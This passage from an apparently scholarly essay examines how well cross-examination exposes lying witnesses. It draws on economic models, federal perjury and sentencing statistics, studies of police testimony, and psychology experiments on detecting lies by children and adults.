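The worst figures in the table apply to tribunals that let one side attack a witness and give the other little chance to respond. American trials already allow redirect, so the relevant comparison for an ordinary trial is between 76.8% without questioning and 77.4% or 76.0% with cross-examination and redirect. These differences are small and come from invented inputs, so they are a weak argument for abolishing cross-examination.

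Defenders of cross-examination can also say that a count of correct decisions gives too little weight to exposing deceit. In the first example, plaintiffs who withhold a test win 32 of every 1,000 lawsuits when there is no questioning, 17 with cross-examination and redirect, and six with cross-examination alone. But with cross-examination alone, 61 honest plaintiffs who were in the right lose after failing the questions. Redirect reduces that number to seven.

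Posner's deterrence argument is a stronger reply. Plaintiffs who withhold evidence in the model never drop their cases, because if they fail, they only lose a case they deserved to lose. A real plaintiff might also lose customers or have to pay the other side's costs. Suppose $50,000 is at stake. Under cross-examination alone, a plaintiff who withholds a test has a 15% chance of winning, worth $7,500 on average. An extra loss of $9,000 for failing would deter him. An honest plaintiff would risk the same loss but still expect to gain about $24,000, so he would continue with the case.

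With redirect, more withholding plaintiffs pass, and deterring them would take an extra loss of about $42,000. Harsh questioning therefore deters withholding with a smaller extra loss, though honest plaintiffs bear much of the burden. Deterrence also can't be complete, as in the lie-detection model of Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof. If every withholding plaintiff dropped his case, the judge would stop counting failures against anyone, and withholding would be profitable again.

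In the first example, cross-examination with redirect also saves money, cutting the two sides' spending on searching from about 9.8% of the amount at stake to 8.8%. Fluet and Lanzi noted that society might accept slightly less accurate decisions in return for such savings, but the figures leave out the cost of preparing the questions.

Sanchirico could object that Fluet and Lanzi assume what he was trying to explain, because they choose in advance how well the questions can separate honest plaintiffs from deceitful ones. Their model leaves out invented stories that a questioner could break down. It shows how a partisan lawyer can misuse a test of a given quality, but not how good a test cross-examination is when a witness like Keane lies.

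## How often false testimony is told, caught and punished

Court records can't show directly how many liars trials catch, because an undetected lie reads like honest testimony in the transcript. Judges and jurors disbelieve some lies, but they usually don't record which. Prosecutors and judges punish a few of the liars, and only those punishments are regularly counted.

### Perjury charges in federal courts

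Federal prosecutors charged 79,029 defendants in the year to September 2025. The U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Criminal Defendants Commenced (Excluding Transfers), by Offense* lists 10 of them under perjury. The next table compares that year and 2021 with older figures from Cooter and Emons.

| Period | Perjury | All federal criminal cases or defendants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 and 1957 | 161 cases | 56,859 | 1 in 353 |
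| 1997 | 87 cases | nearly 50,000 | about 1 in 570 |
| Year to September 2021 | 16 defendants | 74,328 | about 1 in 4,600 |
| Year to September 2025 | 10 defendants | 79,029 | about 1 in 7,900 |

The counts for the three years in between were 11, 11 and 8. Cooter and Emons's figures show that the share fell by more than a third in the 40 years before 1997, although they wrote that it had changed little. It has since fallen by more than 90%. A surge in immigration cases has increased the total, but without them the 2025 share is still only about 1 in 4,700.

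Some of the drop from 87 to 10 may come from different ways of counting. The offenses in the courts' table add up exactly to the total, so each defendant is listed under only one, and someone charged with both fraud and perjury may be listed under fraud. The 1997 figure may have included such people, but this is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

Newer figures come from the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC) at Syracuse University, which obtains case records from the Justice Department. For the fiscal year that began in October 2025, TRAC shows two prosecutions by May under section 1621 of the U.S. Code, the general perjury statute, and two by March under section 1623, which covers lies in court. It also shows eight convictions under section 1621, presumably because most of those cases began in earlier years. These counts probably include only lead charges, meaning the main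 charge against each defendant, and so miss perjury charged alongside a more serious crime. TRAC doesn't state this on its statute pages, but its monthly bulletin, *Prosecutions for June 2026* (2026), ranks prosecutions by lead charge. TRAC's *Prosecutions for 2025* counts 85,645 federal prosecutions of all kinds in the previous fiscal year.

Prosecutors can also charge a lying witness with a related offense. In 2025 the courts listed 187 defendants under obstruction of justice and 325 under false statements. Most of the false-statement defendants probably didn't lie in court, because the main false-statement law requires no oath and, as the Congressional Research Service explains, exempts what parties and their lawyers submit to a judge during a case. Obstruction includes threatening witnesses and destroying evidence as well as lying, and the courts' table doesn't count these separately.

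All these figures are federal, so they leave out perjury cases in state courts, which hold most American trials. Within the federal system, civil witnesses like Keane seem especially unlikely to be prosecuted. Cooter and Emons cited a search of computer records, published in 1998, that found 25 federal prosecutions for perjury in civil cases.

### Longer sentences for defendants who lie

Perjury statistics also leave out the extra time a judge can add to a defendant's sentence for the original crime if he lied at his own trial. Judges impose this punishment much more often than they sentence people for perjury.

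The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dunnigan* (1993). Five witnesses testified that Sharon Dunnigan had taken part in a cocaine business. Dunnigan, the only defense witness, denied everything. On cross-examination the prosecutor asked whether Edward Dickerson had ever bought crack from her, and she said no. The prosecutor then called Dickerson, who described buying it from her while the authorities monitored the sale. The jury convicted her. The judge raised her offense level, the number that largely determines a federal sentence, from 22 to 24 and sentenced her to 51 months.

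An appeals court threw out the sentence increase because it expected judges to impose one on every defendant who testified and was convicted. The Supreme Court unanimously restored it. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed that a convicted defendant may not have lied, since she may have misremembered or truthfully described acting under duress that the jury found insufficient. If the defendant objects to the increase, the judge must therefore find every element of perjury before imposing it.

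Increasing a defendant's sentence for perjury at trial is much easier than prosecuting the perjury separately. The judge has already heard the evidence, needs no new jury, and only has to find perjury more likely than not. In a manual that is now archived, the U.S. Department of Justice told prosecutors to request the increase whenever perjury occurred at trial, even if the lie was not flagrant. Federal sentencing guideline 3C1.1 adds two offense levels, which raises the recommended range for a first-time offender at level 15 from 18–24 months to 24–30. According to the Congressional Research Service, the increase ranges from nothing at the lowest offense levels to 68 months at the highest.

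In fiscal 2025, federal judges applied guideline 3C1.1, a two-level increase for obstructing justice, to 1,355 of the 61,239 people in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Chapter Three Adjustments*, or 2.2%. The increase covers perjury as well as many other kinds of obstruction, such as threatening a witness, destroying evidence, skipping a court date or lying to a probation officer, and the Commission doesn't report them separately. Judges sentenced 13 people under the separate guideline for perjury, which also covers bribing a witness.

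In the same year, 1,363 defendants were convicted at trial, while more than 75,000 pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Criminal Defendants Disposed of, by Type of Disposition*. Lying on the stand could therefore explain most of the sentence increases only if judges had given one for that reason to roughly half or more of the defendants convicted at trial, and many defendants never testify.

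Sentence increases are more common for crimes that go to trial more often. Judges imposed them on 15.7% of people sentenced under the first-degree murder guideline and on 0.1% of those sentenced for illegally entering or remaining in the country. About 13% of homicide defendants went to trial, compared with 0.1% of those charged with illegal reentry. Defendants lying at trial would produce this pattern, but someone facing a murder charge also has more reason to threaten a witness.

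The Commission's figures also have smaller gaps. Its *2025 Guideline Application Frequencies* reports that about 8% of cases lacked complete information, and that the count by person covers only the guideline that determined each sentence. The 1,355 is therefore a rough upper limit on the number of defendants punished for perjury at trial, and the true number is probably far lower.

### Why prosecutors leave most lies alone

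Many lies under oath go uncharged, partly because it is hard to prove that a witness lied knowingly and partly because prosecutors, judges and jurors expect certain lies. The criminologist Franklin Zimring, quoted by Cooter and Emons, pointed out that nobody expects a second trial for perjury when a jury convicts a defendant who denied the crime under oath. Witnesses who conveniently forget things are rarely charged either.

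The Supreme Court took a similar view in older decisions about contempt, a judge's power to punish people who obstruct the court. It reasoned that trial courts ordinarily have to sort true testimony from false, so a lie alone generally doesn't obstruct them. A judge who thinks Keane is lying can rule against him, but can't easily punish him on the spot.

A prosecutor who has just won a conviction can ask for a longer sentence instead of starting a perjury case. A civil suit has no prosecutor, so Hart would have to persuade one to spend time on a dispute over a boat. If the jury had disbelieved Keane, the lie would have done little harm.

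Prosecutors seem to act mainly when the proof is unusually clear or another charge has failed. They couldn't convict Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, of spying for the Soviet Union, but they convicted him of perjury. Cooter and Emons also mentioned a surgeon who repeatedly inflated his credentials as an expert witness, a lawyer who lied about a conflict of interest, and a clergyman who lied in his suit against a newspaper that had reported his affair. In cases like these, documents or several witnesses can often prove the lie.

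Of the 14 federal perjury defendants whose cases ended in the year to September 2025, 13 pleaded guilty and one had the case dismissed. That guilty-plea rate is about the same as the 92% for all federal defendants, although perjury is supposed to be much harder to prove. Prosecutors choosing their cases carefully would explain this, but 14 cases are too few to be sure.

The 1973 committee of British lawyers that wanted victims of perjury to be able to sue also wrote that there appeared to be very few prosecutions compared with the number of times perjury "is clearly committed". It added that some evidence misleads a court enough to change the verdict but doesn't meet the legal definition of perjury. These were experienced lawyers' impressions, which would draw on the lies they had noticed.

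### Lies by police officers

Researchers have paid particular attention to police officers, who testify often and can lose a case if a judge finds that they searched someone illegally. *Broken Trust* (Eichen, 2024), a policy analysis for the Cato Institute, reviews this research. Many of the lies it describes concern how officers found evidence rather than whether the defendant committed the crime. An officer might falsely claim that a suspect consented to a search, or that drugs found in a pocket had been in plain view.

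In a 1992 study of Chicago, Myron Orfield asked judges, prosecutors and public defenders how often they disbelieved police testimony. On average, judges estimated 18% of the time, prosecutors 19% and public defenders 21%. Prosecutors rely on the police, yet their answer was almost the same as the public defenders'. These estimates are recollections of disbelief rather than a count of lies, and a judge may disbelieve an honest officer or believe a dishonest one. Most of the judges and public defenders, and almost half the prosecutors, thought police lied more often than anyone disbelieved them.

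Documented cases are much rarer. The *New York Times* found more than 25 cases between 2015 and 2018 in which judges or prosecutors had concluded that a key part of a New York City officer's testimony was probably untrue. The radio station WNYC reviewed more than a thousand court records and found over 120 officers with at least one documented credibility problem in ten years. These numbers are minimums, because reporters could find only the lies that someone had exposed and written down. Neither count includes the officers who testified truthfully.

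Other researchers watched the police directly. Jerome Skolnick spent two years with officers in a city of about 400,000 people in the 1960s, and Richard Uviller spent eight months with New York officers in the 1980s. Both reported that officers altered facts to make searches look legal. In 1994, after a two-year investigation, New York's Mollen Commission called falsification one of the most common forms of police corruption. Observers may see lies that never reach a court record, but Skolnick and Uviller each studied a single city, and the commission was looking for misconduct.

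Police accounts of drug arrests in New York changed sharply after *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), in which the Supreme Court required state courts to exclude illegally obtained evidence. Officers could avoid the new rule by testifying that a suspect had dropped drugs on the ground, since picking them up required no search. Researchers compared misdemeanor drug arrests in the same six months before and after the decision. The share in which police reported finding drugs hidden on the suspect fell from 35% to 3%, while the share in which they reported that the suspect had dropped or thrown drugs rose from 17% to 43%.

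An honest police force could have produced some of this change by giving up illegal searches. Of every 100 arrests before the decision, 35 involved hidden drugs, 17 dropped drugs, and 48 something else. If all but two of the hidden-drug arrests had stopped, the 17 dropped-drug arrests would make up 25% of the remaining 67. Police reported dropped drugs in 43% of arrests. Suspects might have started dropping drugs more often, or officers might have looked for people who did, but it is hard to see why either would happen so suddenly. A separate study found that reports of abandoned drugs more than doubled.

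This comparison doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about who was lying, so it is better evidence than the surveys. But it doesn't show which particular statements were false, and it covers one kind of arrest in one city more than 60 years ago. Applying its rate to Keane, or to a pedestrian who saw a car crash, would be a guess.

Eichen argues that close relationships between police, prosecutors and judges help explain why officers are rarely punished for perjury. A prosecutor who charges an officer may soon need that officer's colleagues as witnesses in other cases.

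### The Chicago paternity cases

Cooter and Emons cite a 1954 report on lying in paternity suits. Judges of the Chicago Municipal Court had for years sent parties to a private laboratory for polygraph tests, which measure bodily reactions to questions. Two of the laboratory's examiners reported on six years of this work, covering 312 disputed cases, and concluded that 93% of the people they tested had lied under oath about their sexual relationship.

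In these cases, the parties disagreed and a judge wanted help. If a woman swears that she slept with a man and he swears that she didn't, one of them is almost certainly lying. A sample of only such disputes would contain about 50% liars even if nearly everyone told the truth in other lawsuits.

The examiners also counted small lies with large ones. Some men denied any sexual relationship, while some women exaggerated how many times they had had intercourse during the period of conception, which might not have affected the finding of who the father was. The quoted results rest on the polygraph examiners' own judgment, without an independent test of who had lied. If they wrongly marked many honest people as liars, the total would be too high, and they had a business interest in finding that courts needed them.

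The study is good evidence that people with a lot at stake often lie about sex, but it can't support an estimate for witnesses in general. Cooter and Emons were too confident when they cited it as part of the "overwhelming evidence" that slanted testimony is endemic.

### How likely a liar is to be punished

The chance of punishment is the number of punished liars divided by the number of liars. Defendants at their own trials need a separate estimate because judges can punish them for lying by increasing their sentences. Suppose half of the 1,363 people convicted at trial testified and 80% of those lied, which makes about 545 liars. If one in ten of the 1,355 sentence increases was for lying at trial, judges punished about 25% of these liars, and if three in ten were, judges punished about 75%.

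A defendant who lies and is acquitted escapes the increase, so it belongs with *L*, the loss from exposure, in the formula for when a lie is worthwhile. Suppose a first-time offender faces 18 months and would get six more if the jury rejected his lie. Lying gives him a shorter expected sentence than admitting the crime on the stand as long as his chance of conviction is below 18/24, or 75%. If judges impose the increase on only half of failed liars, the threshold rises to 86%. Courts convicted 88% of the federal defendants who went to trial in 2025, so the increase could make lying a bad choice for many of them. Staying silent would avoid the risk of the increase and is often better than confessing.

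For other witnesses, both the number of liars and the number punished are uncertain. Federal courts tried 1,555 defendants to a verdict in the year to September 2025. If ten witnesses per defendant testified, not counting the defendants themselves, there were 15,550 in all. As few as two may have been punished, because most of the ten people charged with perjury may have lied in civil cases, before grand juries or in sworn documents. The number could be as high as 30 if many perjury charges are recorded under other offenses. The next table counts everyone charged as punished, since nearly all perjury defendants plead guilty.

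| Share of witnesses who lie | Number of liars | Chance of punishment if 2 are punished | If 10 are punished | If 30 are punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 311 | 0.6% | 3.2% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 1,555 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| 30% | 4,665 | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The rates in the table range from about one in 2,300 to one in ten. Most are below 2%, and the 0.1% invented for Keane is near the bottom. At that rate, he would lie if his chance of exposure was below 71%. The threshold would be 67% at a rate of 0.6%, and 49% at 3.2%. At 9.6% it would be only 3%, so the threat of prosecution would deter him almost by itself.

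That last figure holds only if lying is rare and hidden prosecutions are common, and neither is likely for a civil witness. But it shows why a low count of prosecutions doesn't by itself prove that perjury law is weak. As with Posner's point about exposed lies, the count would be low whether the law deterred nearly everyone or prosecutors ignored most liars. The jurists' complaints and the evidence about police make the second explanation more plausible, but neither provides a rate.

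An individual witness can also misjudge his risk by relying on these averages. Keane's risk is close to zero unless someone finds the mechanic and the invoice. It is then well above average, because prosecutors choose cases with that kind of proof.

### What an audit would add

The share of witnesses who lie is unknown, but researchers could estimate it by checking testimony that nobody had reason to suspect. They might pick 1,000 witnesses at random from cases where body cameras, store video or phone location records covered the disputed events. Reviewers who didn't know the verdict would compare each sworn account with that evidence. Where the two differed, a second group would decide whether an honest person could have made the same mistake.

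If 5% of the witnesses, or 50 people, had lied, a sample of that size would estimate the rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, which would rule out most of the rates in the table. Researchers could also check which of the 50 the judge or jury had believed, and so measure for the first time how often lying witnesses are exposed. The sample would be far too small to measure punishment. If each liar had a 0.6% chance of being charged, fewer than one of the 50 would be expected to face a charge, so the number punished would still have to come from court records, including a breakdown of the reasons for each sentence increase.

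Researchers could improve on the paternity study by DNA testing a random sample of families in which someone had sworn to who the father was, instead of families a judge found suspicious. The test would show whether the testimony was right, but not whether it was a lie, because a mother who named the wrong man might have believed what she said.

DNA testing has also revealed lies in criminal cases, and the National Registry of Exonerations records whether perjury or a false accusation contributed to each wrongful conviction. The registry includes only people who were convicted and later cleared by new evidence, so it can't show how often witnesses lie when the verdict is right, or how often a lie leads to an acquittal. Testing stored evidence from a random set of old convictions would remove some of that bias, but only for crimes that leave biological traces.

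An officer who knows his camera is on may lie less than one who doesn't, and the most important events in a fraud case are often private conversations. No camera recorded the mechanic warning Keane, so an audit of recorded events would probably understate how often people in Keane's position lie.

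## Whether questioning separates liars from honest witnesses

In laboratory studies, unlike in court, psychologists know who is lying because they tell participants whether to lie. They can therefore measure both the share of liars and the share of honest people who fail the same test, and a fact-finder needs both rates.

### Watching and listening

In the simplest experiments, people watch a speaker and guess whether the speaker is lying. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without aids or training. On average, they were right 54% of the time. They recognized 47% of the lies and mistook 39% of the true statements for lies.

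If 20% of witnesses lie, observers this accurate would disbelieve 94 liars and 312 honest people out of 1,000 witnesses. Of the witnesses they disbelieved, 23% would be lying, compared with 18% of those they believed. These observers disbelieve liars at only 1.2 times the rate they disbelieve honest people. That ratio would have to exceed four before a disbelieved witness was more likely to be lying than telling the truth.

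*Why do lie-catchers fail* (2011) tested whether such results arise because observers look for the wrong signs or because liars give few signs to find. The findings pointed to weak signs as the main cause, and observers rarely relied on the wrong ones. *False Accuracy in Criminal Trials* cites a 2003 analysis of 116 studies, which likewise found that most nonverbal behavior is unrelated to lying. Griffin points out that liars look away no more often than honest speakers do, although Levine (2018) noted that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact. But such beliefs may not guide people's judgments. Observers are especially likely to suspect people who seem incompetent, and an honest witness who speaks badly in public can easily seem so.

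Experience doesn't appear to make people better at detecting lies. Police officers and trial judges do about as well as anyone else, perhaps because they rarely learn about the lies they missed. People also overrate their own ability. In one survey Griffin cites, participants thought on average that they could detect 82% of lies in conversation. American judges still tell jurors to consider how a witness behaves, and during the COVID pandemic many courts delayed trials because masks would hide witnesses' faces.

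Seeing a witness may make judgments worse. Observers who had only a silent picture did worst, while those who heard a recording or read a transcript did better. Observers also did better than chance when witnesses wore a niqab, which covers the face except the eyes, or a hijab, which covers the hair and neck. The researchers suggested that veils made people listen instead of watching. This explains the niqab result better than the hijab result, since a hijab leaves the face visible. These findings fit Sanchirico's prediction that the useful signs are in what a witness says, but a test can beat chance and still be weak.

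### Questions a liar didn't expect

Questioning may produce signs of lying that a passive observer would never see. *Assessing the Veracity of Children's Reports* (Saykaly, 2015) describes two experiments in which the psychologist Aldert Vrij and colleagues tried to produce such signs. In one, pairs of people had either been to a restaurant together or invented a story about going. An interviewer asked each person alone about details that people rarely prepare for, such as where they had sat in relation to the door and who had finished first. The liars answered these questions significantly worse than the honest pairs did. Keane and his brother would have the same trouble if Hart's lawyer asked each of them who paid for lunch.

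In the other experiment, half the speakers had to tell their story backwards, which takes extra mental effort. Police trainees who watched the recordings judged these stories more accurately than stories in the normal order. They said the liars looked more nervous and seemed to be thinking harder.

Unexpected questions may work differently on children. Liu and colleagues (2010) put them to children aged 10 to 12 who were describing either a real event or an invented one. The liars had planned their stories more and were more willing than the honest children to answer, so a juror who treated "I don't remember" as a sign of lying would have tended to suspect the honest children.

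Another method, the strategic use of evidence, relies on outside facts that the questioner withholds until the suspect has committed to a story. If Hart's lawyer shows Keane the invoice first, Keane can fit his story around it, as an honest dealer could. If she first asks whether he heard from the mechanic that week, Keane has a reason to leave out the invoice that an honest dealer would not have. Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Deception Via Strategic Disclosure of Evidence*, tested the timing of disclosure with 116 observers. They pointed out that research on lying had largely ignored the evidence that investigators often hold.

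The method has some support, but nobody knows how large the benefit is. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more often than innocent ones, and that guilty suspects did so more when the interviewer disclosed it late or gradually instead of at the start. But the review also found signs that smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits, which often happens when small experiments that find nothing go unpublished. The review measured contradictions, not correct verdicts, so its results don't show what share of liars a jury would catch.

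More recent work also gives reason for caution. In *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies* (2024), the timing of disclosure didn't affect how much new information suspects gave. The strength of the evidence had no clear effect either, but the researchers' attempts to vary it didn't consistently change how strong it seemed. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* (2025), a briefing for police, still recommends late or gradual disclosure. But because real interviews are less predictable than laboratory ones, it recommends that officers learn to adapt the method instead of following a protocol. In court, the method also requires evidence that the witness doesn't know the lawyer has.

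### A mock trial with lying children

Saykaly tested unexpected questions and backward storytelling together in a mock courtroom. A research assistant visited 88 children aged 9 to 12 at home and played games with them, including the board game Operation with half of them. The assistant asked half of the children to lie about whether they had played it. Some of these children later denied playing Operation when they had, and others described playing it when they hadn't. The remaining children told the truth.

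About a week later, each child testified before a mock judge. On direct examination, a mock lawyer asked open-ended questions about the visit. On cross-examination, the child had to tell the story backwards, answer questions such as who had sat closest to the door, and then tell the story forwards. The lawyer didn't accuse anyone of lying or suggest any answers. Then 88 university students each watched four of the children, two honest and two lying, and judged each child once after direct examination and again after cross-examination.

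After direct examination, the students recognized 28% of the lies and disbelieved 30% of the honest accounts. After cross-examination, they recognized 41% of the lies but disbelieved 38% of the honest accounts. Their overall accuracy rose from 49% to 52%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cross-examination made the students more suspicious of both liars and honest witnesses, but not measurably better at telling them apart.

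The next table shows what a fact-finder should conclude from these results about a speaker who fails. The first row is the invented test that gave Keane a 60% chance of exposure.

| Test | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Chance that a person who fails is lying, if 20% lie | The same chance, if 50% lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented test | 60% | 20% | 43% | 75% |
| Watching a speaker (Bond and DePaulo) | 47% | 39% | 23% | 55% |
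| Mock trial, direct examination only (Saykaly) | 28% | 30% | 19% | 48% |
| Mock trial, after cross-examination (Saykaly) | 41% | 38% | 21% | 52% |

In the mock trial, a fact-finder should have given almost no weight to the students' disbelief. At the favorable ends of the study's margins of error, the students would disbelieve 49% of lying children and 31% of honest ones. Even then, in a court where 20% of witnesses lie, a child they disbelieved would have only a 28% chance of lying. These rates are still far worse than the 55% and 5% in Fluet and Lanzi's example with redirect.

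The students had particular trouble with children aged 11 and 12, believing 70% of their false accounts but only 61% of their true ones. They did better with the younger children, believing 61% of the false accounts and 73% of the true ones. Over both ages, they recognized only 39% of the invented descriptions of the game as false, which is worrying because a false accusation also describes something that didn't happen.

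If Keane faced a test this weak, he would have a 41% chance of being exposed. He is better off lying whenever that chance is below 71%, so he would lie without much hesitation. An honest dealer who gave the same denial would have a 38% chance of losing the jury's trust.

This counts against the claim that extra mental effort exposes liars, but it tests only part of Sanchirico's theory. The lawyers followed a script, so they couldn't keep returning to a weak answer as Hart's lawyer would. They also had no phone bill or toll record to contradict the children. Saykaly suggested that giving any testimony may already stretch a child's mental capacity, so that harder questions trouble honest children as much as liars. Adults might have more capacity to spare when they tell the truth, which would explain why Vrij's methods worked better on them.

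### What hostile questions do to honest witnesses

Cross-examiners usually ask leading questions and often suggest that the witness is wrong or lying. *Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) reviews studies that imitate this. In the first of their own experiments, Zajac and Hayne took children aged 5 and 6 on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked the children what they remembered and then asked them four yes-or-no questions.

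Eight months after that, the children watched a recording of the interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong. For example, the interviewer might suggest to a child who said she had tried on handcuffs that she only said so because somebody told her to. 85% of the children changed at least one answer, and 33% changed all four. They changed right answers as readily as wrong ones. Their final answers were no more accurate than guesses, even among children whose first answers had all been right. When Zajac and Hayne repeated the experiment with children aged 9 and 10, the children changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, but they still changed 43% of the right ones.

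Later experiments help explain why. Repeating the original questions lowered children's accuracy, but cross-examination lowered it several times as much. Children did just as badly when the cross-examination came within three days of the first interview, so forgetting isn't the main cause. A week after cross-examination, an adult who had been on the trip asked the original questions again, and the children's accuracy returned to its earlier level, so they had given in to the questioner without losing their memories. Redirect could recover some true answers in the same way, although the jury would have heard the child give both answers.

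Some children also don't understand the questions. Perry and colleagues (1995) showed children and adolescents a short video and asked about it in either simple language or lawyers' language, with double negatives and several questions in one. When participants thought they had understood a question in lawyers' language, they were right only 54% of the time. A witness who doesn't realize she has misunderstood can't ask the lawyer to explain.

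Zajac and colleagues studied transcripts of real trials in which children aged 5 to 13 testified that someone had sexually abused them. Under cross-examination, 75% of the children changed at least part of their testimony. Unlike in the police station experiments, nobody could check whether the changes made the testimony more accurate.

Cross-examination can make adults less accurate too. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (2011), Valentine and Maras showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. Some watched alone. Others watched in pairs and discussed it, not knowing that their partner had seen a slightly different version, and picked up mistakes from each other. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined all the students, after which those who had watched alone were no longer more accurate than the rest. Of the 22 students,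 16 changed at least one of four critical answers, and overall accuracy fell by about a quarter. No student changed all four, so adults may be harder to sway than small children, but a sample of 22 is too small to show by how much.

### What the same questions do to liars

None of those witnesses was lying, so the experiments show only the damage cross-examination can do. Wigmore's claim depends on what happens to liars. In *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, Fogliati and Bussey (2015) staged an event for 149 schoolchildren, most of them about 6 or 9 years old. They coached some to report wrongdoing they hadn't seen and others to deny wrongdoing they had seen. A third group saw the wrongdoing and had no coaching. Each child then had a direct examination, followed by either a repeat of it or a cross-examination.

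Most of the coached children lied at first. Cross-examination got more of them to tell the truth than a second direct examination did, as Wigmore would have expected. But it also led children who had truthfully reported the wrongdoing to take back their reports, and it made children less accurate about neutral events.

*The Diagnostic Value of Children's Responses to Cross-Examination Questioning* (2016) tested whether a court could use such changes to identify liars. Children aged 6 to 11 played computer games with a parent. Half of the parents then coached their children to claim two activities that never happened, while the other children did both. The researchers kept the 56 children who said in a first interview that both had happened, so liars and honest children began with the same story. Under cross-examination, the liars became more accurate and the honest children correspondingly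 less accurate. Their responses didn't distinguish liars from honest children. Neutral questions didn't either, because most children repeated what they had said before.

Both results make sense if cross-examination leads children to change their first story, whether or not it was true. Suppose 200 of 1,000 children lie, and half of the liars and half of the honest children reverse their stories under hostile questioning. The court hears 800 true accounts before the questioning and 500 after it. If 800 of the children had lied, the number of true accounts would have risen from 200 to 500. A reversal doesn't help the court decide whether a child's first story was true in either case, because liars and honest children are equally likely to reverse theirs.

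Some honest witnesses, like some liars, change their testimony under cross-examination. A lawyer who can't tell which reversals came from honest witnesses could therefore watch many liars admit the truth and reasonably conclude that cross-examination works.

Better questions may expose lying children without misleading as many honest ones. Fogliati's 2014 doctoral thesis, *The effects of cross-examination on children's reports*, includes a further experiment with 157 children aged 8 to 10. An alternative form of cross-examination uncovered as many coached lies as the conventional form, and more of the honest children kept to their true accounts. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose the alternative questions made half of the liars but only 10% of the honest children reverse their stories. If 200 of 1,000 children were lying, a reversal would mean a 56% chance that the first story was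 false, and the court would hear 820 true accounts instead of 500.

### Whether jurors notice

Even a good question doesn't help if jurors don't understand what the answer reveals. *Expert Evidence*, the psychologist Margaret Kovera's summary of her laboratory's research, covers experiments in which an expert witness relied on flawed research, such as a study with no control group. Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) found that cross-examination didn't seem to make jurors more sensitive to the flaws.

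The problem may begin before the jury hears anything. In a survey, judges were as willing to admit flawed research as valid research, and lawyers were also bad at identifying the flaws. A lawyer who can't see that a control group is missing won't ask about it. Other experts do notice such flaws, but testimony from an opposing expert made jurors more skeptical of expert evidence in general, not better at telling good research from bad. They seemed to assume that experts say what they are paid to say, or that scientists in the field disagree. Saykaly's students reacted to cross-examination in much the same way.

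Cross-examination may, however, help people identify witnesses who are mistaken. In 1979, Wells and colleagues found that people were better at telling accurate eyewitnesses from mistaken ones after an adversarial cross-examination than after a mild one with open-ended questions. Later research found no benefit when someone had already told the eyewitnesses that they had picked the right person, which often happens in real cases.

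### From the laboratory to the courtroom

Liars in these experiments had little to gain and almost nothing to lose. Saykaly's children lied because an assistant asked them to. Keane, by contrast, has $50,000 at stake, months to prepare and a lawyer to rehearse with. He has also chosen to testify. If Posner is right that witnesses who expect to break down under questioning don't testify, liars in court should be better at lying than randomly chosen subjects.

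Other differences between experiments and trials cause the experiments to understate how well cross-examination works. Most questioners in the experiments have no documents such as invoices, no deposition and no time to investigate. Honest adults may also defend a true story more firmly when a lawsuit depends on it than children do when questioned about a pair of handcuffs.

The effect on honest children could be larger or smaller in a real trial. Zajac and colleagues questioned children in a familiar room at school and asked at most about 40 questions, while real cross-examinations can last for hours. Other studies have found that a courtroom setting makes children more anxious and less accurate. But Zajac and colleagues accept that the seriousness of a trial might also protect children from some of these errors, and that experiments can't adequately test this. The laboratory rates therefore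 shouldn't be used directly in a formula for real witnesses, but given those rates, anyone who says that failing cross-examination is strong evidence of lying has the burden of proving it.

A field study could measure how well cross-examination separates liars from honest witnesses in trials with real lawyers and real stakes. The audit of recorded events described earlier would identify witnesses who lied and others who told the truth. Researchers could then present their testimony to mock jurors who hadn't seen the recordings of the events. One group would get only the direct examination, a second would also get the cross-examination, and a third would get the redirect as well. Half of each group would watch a video and half would read a transcript. Comparing the groups would show how often jurors recognized lies, and how often they mistook true testimony for lies, at each stage of questioning.

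The number of witnesses a study needs depends on how well cross-examination works. If jurors disbelieve 60% of liars and 20% of honest witnesses, a study with one juror per witness and about 20 witnesses of each kind would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 47% and 39%, as in Bond and DePaulo's analysis, it would need about 600 of each. In a random sample where 5% of witnesses lied, researchers would have to check 12,000 people to find 600 liars, so they would do better to look for cases in which lies are common. They should also choose recordings that surfaced only after the witness had testified, because a lawyer who already had the recording would have used it, making cross-examination look more effective than it usually is.

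## Whether penalties, checks and competing testimony produce honest answers

In most experiments on questioning, researchers decide who will lie, so the results can't show whether the prospect of exposure or punishment would have stopped the lie. Posner thought cross-examination works mainly by deterring lies in this way. Other experiments let people choose between the truth and a profitable lie, as Keane does before he takes the stand.

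### Two experts and a math problem

In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) ran such an experiment with 324 university students. Most of them acted as jurors and had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a problem from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. A juror gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave the problem blank at no cost. Before choosing, the jurors heard from two other students, the experts, who had seen the right answer. Each expert said "a" or "b", and either could lie.

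One expert was friendly, gaining 50 cents for every juror who answered correctly and losing 50 cents for every juror who didn't. The other was hostile and had the opposite payoffs. With the usual 11 jurors, each expert could win or lose up to $5.50 on a problem. The jurors knew that one expert was friendly and one hostile, but not which was which. The experts sat behind partitions and never spoke to the jurors, so the jurors couldn't judge them by face or voice.

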